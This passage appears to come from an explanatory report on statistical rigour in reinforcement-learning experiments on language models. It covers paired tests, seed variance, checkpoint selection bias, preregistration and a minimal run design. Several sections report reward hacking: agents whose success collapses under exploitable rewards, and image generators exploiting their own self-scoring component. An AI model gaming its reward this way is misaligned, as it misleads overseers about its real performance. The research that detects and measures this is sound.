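Only the last of these four gaps is larger than the chance choice of test questions would usually produce. The results are fair evidence that the hybrid beat the critic's scores alone, but not that it beat the answer check alone. The students don't say how many MATH problems they used. If they used 100, the gated hybrid's 9-point lead over the fixed hybrid would have a z-score of only 1.3.

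The formula assumes that each model answered a separate random set of questions. When both answer the same questions, a paired test is better, because questions that both models solve or both fail can't show which model is stronger. McNemar's test uses only the questions on which they disagree. If one model alone solves b questions and the other alone solves c, the standard error of the difference is

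√( b + c − (b − c)²/n ) / n

Suppose the hybrid alone solved 13 of the 100 questions and the outcome-only model alone solved 6. The gap is still 7 points, but the standard error falls from 5.9 to 4.3 points, and about 300 questions instead of 550 would give 80% power. Researchers need to save every answer to run this test, because the two accuracies don't show which questions each model solved.

### Two published gaps, recalculated

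Palandye and colleagues tested each model on 1,319 GSM8K questions. The outcome-only arm scored 53.75% and the hybrid with λ = 0.1 scored 49.30%. The standard error of this 4.45-point difference is 1.94 points, which gives a z of about 2.3. That passes the usual threshold of 1.96, but they compared four arms with the outcome-only one, and this drop stands out partly because it was surprising. Correcting for four comparisons raises the threshold to about 2.5, so the drop is no longer significant.

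This calculation also leaves out variation between training runs. It estimates what would happen if the same two trained models faced new questions, and Palandye and colleagues trained only one model per arm. If repeating a run with a new seed changes its accuracy with a standard deviation of σ, the standard error of a gap between two single runs becomes

√( SE² + 2σ² )

A σ of just 0.83 points would make the dip insignificant even at the usual threshold. The process-only arm's 10-point lead over the outcome-only arm would remain significant up to a σ of about 3.3 points.

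The best arm in the study by Gao and colleagues beat the outcome reward by 0.86 points on MATH. Its score of 31.44% is consistent with the full test set of 5,000 problems but not the common 500-problem subset, because 31.44% of 500 isn't a whole number. With 5,000 problems per arm, the standard error of the difference is 0.93 points and z is 0.9. Detecting a true gain this small with 80% power would take about 45,000 questions per arm, nine times the size of the test set.

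The same study has better evidence that the repaired step scores helped a little, because all six models did better with them when sampling answers at random. If the scores had no effect, all six differences would have the same sign only about 3% of the time. The team trained each model separately, so this calculation also accounts for some of the random variation in training. However, the six results aren't fully independent, because the models are related and were tested on the same questions.

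### The same model can score differently twice

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, tested nine finished models 20 times each, changing only the seed for sampling answers. They report standard deviations of 5 to 15 points, the largest on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which have 30 and 40 questions. The 15-point figure is probably a range, since the standard deviation of a score on 30 independently sampled answers can't exceed about 9 points. Even so, the gains that several 1.5-billion-parameter models had shown from reinforcement learning were within the chance variation in their starting model's scores.

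Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least 10 evaluation runs on tests as small as 30 questions. Averaging removes most of the noise from sampling answers, but not the uncertainty from using so few questions or a single training run.

### Chance in the training run

The number of runs needed per arm is roughly

runs = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2σ² / Δ²

where Δ is the true gap between the arms. Here σ has to be the standard deviation between runs that differ only in their seed. As *What Broke & Why* warns, the variation between checkpoints of one run is a different quantity and can't replace it. The book puts σ at about 5 points in its own experiments, so detecting a 5-point gap takes 16 runs per arm. The table gives slightly higher numbers than the formula, because researchers have to estimate σ from the same few runs.

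| True gap | Runs per arm if σ is 1 point | Runs per arm if σ is 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 3 | 17 |
| 3 points | 4 | 45 |
| 2 points | 6 | 100 |

Recent studies that repeat their reinforcement learning runs mostly find a σ nearer to 1. In *MLToolBench* (2026), which trains agents to develop machine-learning systems, three runs of an outcome-only arm had a standard deviation of 1.0 point. *DAGent* (2026) reports values below 1.6 for its 8-billion-parameter research agents. These studies started every run from the same fine-tuned model or the same settings, so results could vary more if the entire training pipeline were repeated.

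The spread between runs in one arm may not apply to another. In *PRIOR* (2026), the standard deviation over three seeds was 1.08 points from one starting model and 0.19 from another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) ran the same supervised fine-tuning recipe three times, without reinforcement learning, and got 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. In the weakest run, the model left out the requested answer line 41% of the time, compared with 10% and 3% in the others, so much of the variation may have come from formatting.

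Changing the random seed can also reverse the result of a comparison between rewards. *Why2Speak* (2026) trained models on two objectives, accuracy and faithful reasoning, and measured how much the models' behaviour depended on their reasoning.

| Seed | Accuracy objective | Faithfulness objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.046 | +0.080 |
| 2 | −0.070 | +0.110 |
| 3 | +0.110 | +0.063 |

Running only the second seed would have shown a large advantage for the faithfulness objective, and running only the third would have shown the opposite.

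Matching seeds across arms helps less than matching questions, because different rewards soon lead to different rollouts. *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) compared a new training method with a standard one on three seeds and found gains of 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50 points. Its paired test gives a 95% interval of 1.64 to 4.65 points. Treating the runs as unpaired gives a narrower interval, about 2.4 to 3.9 points.

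Three runs can agree by luck. *CRAX* (2026) ran reinforcement learning 20 times on each of eight simulated control tasks. On two of the tasks, the first three runs were so similar that their confidence interval was narrower than the one from all 20.

### One recipe, three outcomes

An average and a standard deviation can mislead when runs either succeed or collapse. An example is Wang's auxiliary loss with correct predictions, applied to an 8-billion-parameter model in ALFWorld in three runs that differed only in seed.

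| Seed | Course of training | Success late in training | 140-task test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Collapsed at steps 15–20 and stayed at zero | 0% | 0% |
| 42 | At zero from step 20 to 30, then recovered | 72.4% | 85.0% |
| 96 | Reached 71.9% by step 40, then zero by about step 85 | 0% | – |

The average success late in training is 24%, but no single run was close to that figure. If Wang had done only one run, the result would have been either complete failure or 85.0% success, 40 points above the baseline's 45.0%. That 85.0% was also the study's best result with correct predictions at any model size. Researchers should therefore report how many runs collapsed as well as the average.

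Estimating how often a recipe collapses takes many runs. At 95% confidence, three healthy runs rule out only collapse rates above 63%, and ruling out a rate of 10% would take 29 healthy runs. With so few runs, it isn't clear that the correct predictions caused the collapses. A run on shuffled predictions stayed healthy, as did one that gave the correct predictions half the weight. But if each of these two runs had a two-thirds chance of collapsing, both would still stay healthy 11% of the time.

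### Choosing checkpoints and settings

Reporting the best of several checkpoints on the test set inflates accuracy. The students tested their models every 50 steps, or up to four times per run. A score of 74% on 100 questions has a standard error of 4.4 points. If four checkpoints were equally good and their errors were independent, the highest score would be about 4.5 points too high on average. Using the same questions each time makes the errors correlated, which reduces this inflation but doesn't remove it.

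*What Broke & Why* describes a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on about 36 trivia questions and 55.6% on a 500-question test. Wang found a similar drop in an arm that rewarded agents for expressing confidence. That arm matched the baseline at 49.5% in small tests during training but scored 38.6% on the 140-task test, 5.5 points below the average of three baseline runs.

Choosing the best checkpoint also makes reward hacking harder to diagnose, because it shows only the peak of a run that rose and then collapsed. Researchers should report the final checkpoint and the whole curve. *MLToolBench* reported every run's final checkpoint and didn't use test results to choose among checkpoints. Gao and colleagues reported early results for the arms that collapsed and final results for the rest. This made the collapsed arms look better, so it doesn't weaken the evidence that they collapsed.

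Tuning creates the same bias. If nine settings work equally well, the best of nine runs will be about 1.5 standard deviations above average by chance. An arm that gets nine tries therefore has an advantage over an arm that gets one, as the hard gate did in the study by Tu and colleagues. Palandye and colleagues avoided this problem by using identical settings in every arm, but the shared learning rate may still suit one reward better than another. A fairer method is to give each arm the same number of tries, choose the best setting on a separate validation set and retrain it with new seeds.

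### Stopping before the hacking starts

A short run can end while an exploitable reward still looks harmless. On the harder version of Wang's simulated shop, the agent with the prediction reward kept pace with its baseline for about 60 steps, but its success rate was zero from about step 105. In mathematics, Cheng and Rahman and their colleagues saw failures appear as late as steps 270 and 400, well beyond the length of the students' runs.

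A flat curve isn't a good reason to stop either. *What Broke & Why* reports that reward and accuracy curves trailed changes in the model by roughly 50 to 100 steps, and advises researchers to measure this lag on their own systems. Stopping an arm as soon as its score looks good also gives it less training than the others, which makes the comparison unfair.

### Recording predictions in advance

Preregistration, or writing down predictions before seeing the results, stops researchers from presenting a later explanation as a prediction. Wang published a cryptographic hash of each prediction, a code that would no longer match if anyone changed the text.

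Some of the predictions failed. Wang expected smaller models to collapse earlier, but success reached zero at step 30 with 1.7 billion parameters, step 85 with 4 billion and step 65 with 8 billion. Wang also expected the random reward to cause a complete collapse, but it didn't. Readers can tell from the record that Wang's explanation for the order of the collapses, a race between learning to predict and learning the task, came afterwards and still needs a test. Wang's rule was to register predictions only before runs finished, so early results could have influenced some of them.

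Researchers can also set their criteria for failure in advance. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained image generators on scores from the generators' own image-understanding component. Before the experiment, they decided to count a drop of more than 4 points on an outside benchmark as exploitation. The drop was 7.6 points even with a frozen scorer.

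Chen and Pan ran five seeds per arm. In every run where training could also alter the scorer, its scores diverged further from those of outside judges than in any run with a frozen scorer. If the arms were equivalent, the chance of complete separation in the predicted direction would be 1 in 252. The chance of complete separation in either direction would be 1 in 10 with three runs per arm and 1 in 35 with four. Four runs per arm is therefore the smallest number at which complete separation is significant at the 5% level in a two-sided test that makes no assumption about how the results are distributed.

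### A minimum design for a small budget

Twelve training runs are enough for a first diagnosis.

| Part | Minimum |
|---|---|
| Arms | Untrained model, outcome only, fixed-weight hybrid, gated hybrid |
| Seeds | Four for each of the three trained arms |
| Settings | The same data, penalties, rollouts per prompt and number of updates, with equal tuning |
| Logged during training | Proxy and true reward on the same rollouts, shares of all-wrong and all-right groups, response length, truncation |
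| Final test | At least 1,000 questions kept out of training, tuning and checkpoint selection, with every answer saved |
| Reading | 50 high-scoring responses per arm, graded by someone who doesn't know the arm |
| Stopping rule | A fixed number of updates, at least twice as many as the proxy reward took to level off in a pilot run |

Before the first full run, the team should write down its main comparison, the smallest gap that would matter, its definition of a collapse and a prediction for each arm. A run may stop early only if its true reward has stayed at zero for a set period, such as 100 updates, and a run stopped this way counts as a collapse. The team should report every run's final checkpoint and shouldn't add seeds in response to a promising result.

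If σ is 1 point, four runs per arm have 80% power to detect a gap of about 2.4 points on a fixed set of questions. If σ is 4.4 points, as in the fine-tuning example, the gap has to be about 10.5 points for the same power. Four runs per arm can therefore reveal a frequent collapse or a large gain, but they usually can't confirm an improvement of 1 or 2 points.

A team that can do only eight runs should drop the gated arm and keep four seeds each for the outcome-only and hybrid arms. Any further runs should depend on the result. If the hybrid does better, the next arm should be a placebo with shuffled dense scores. If it fails, the team should repeat both arms with mean-only normalisation.
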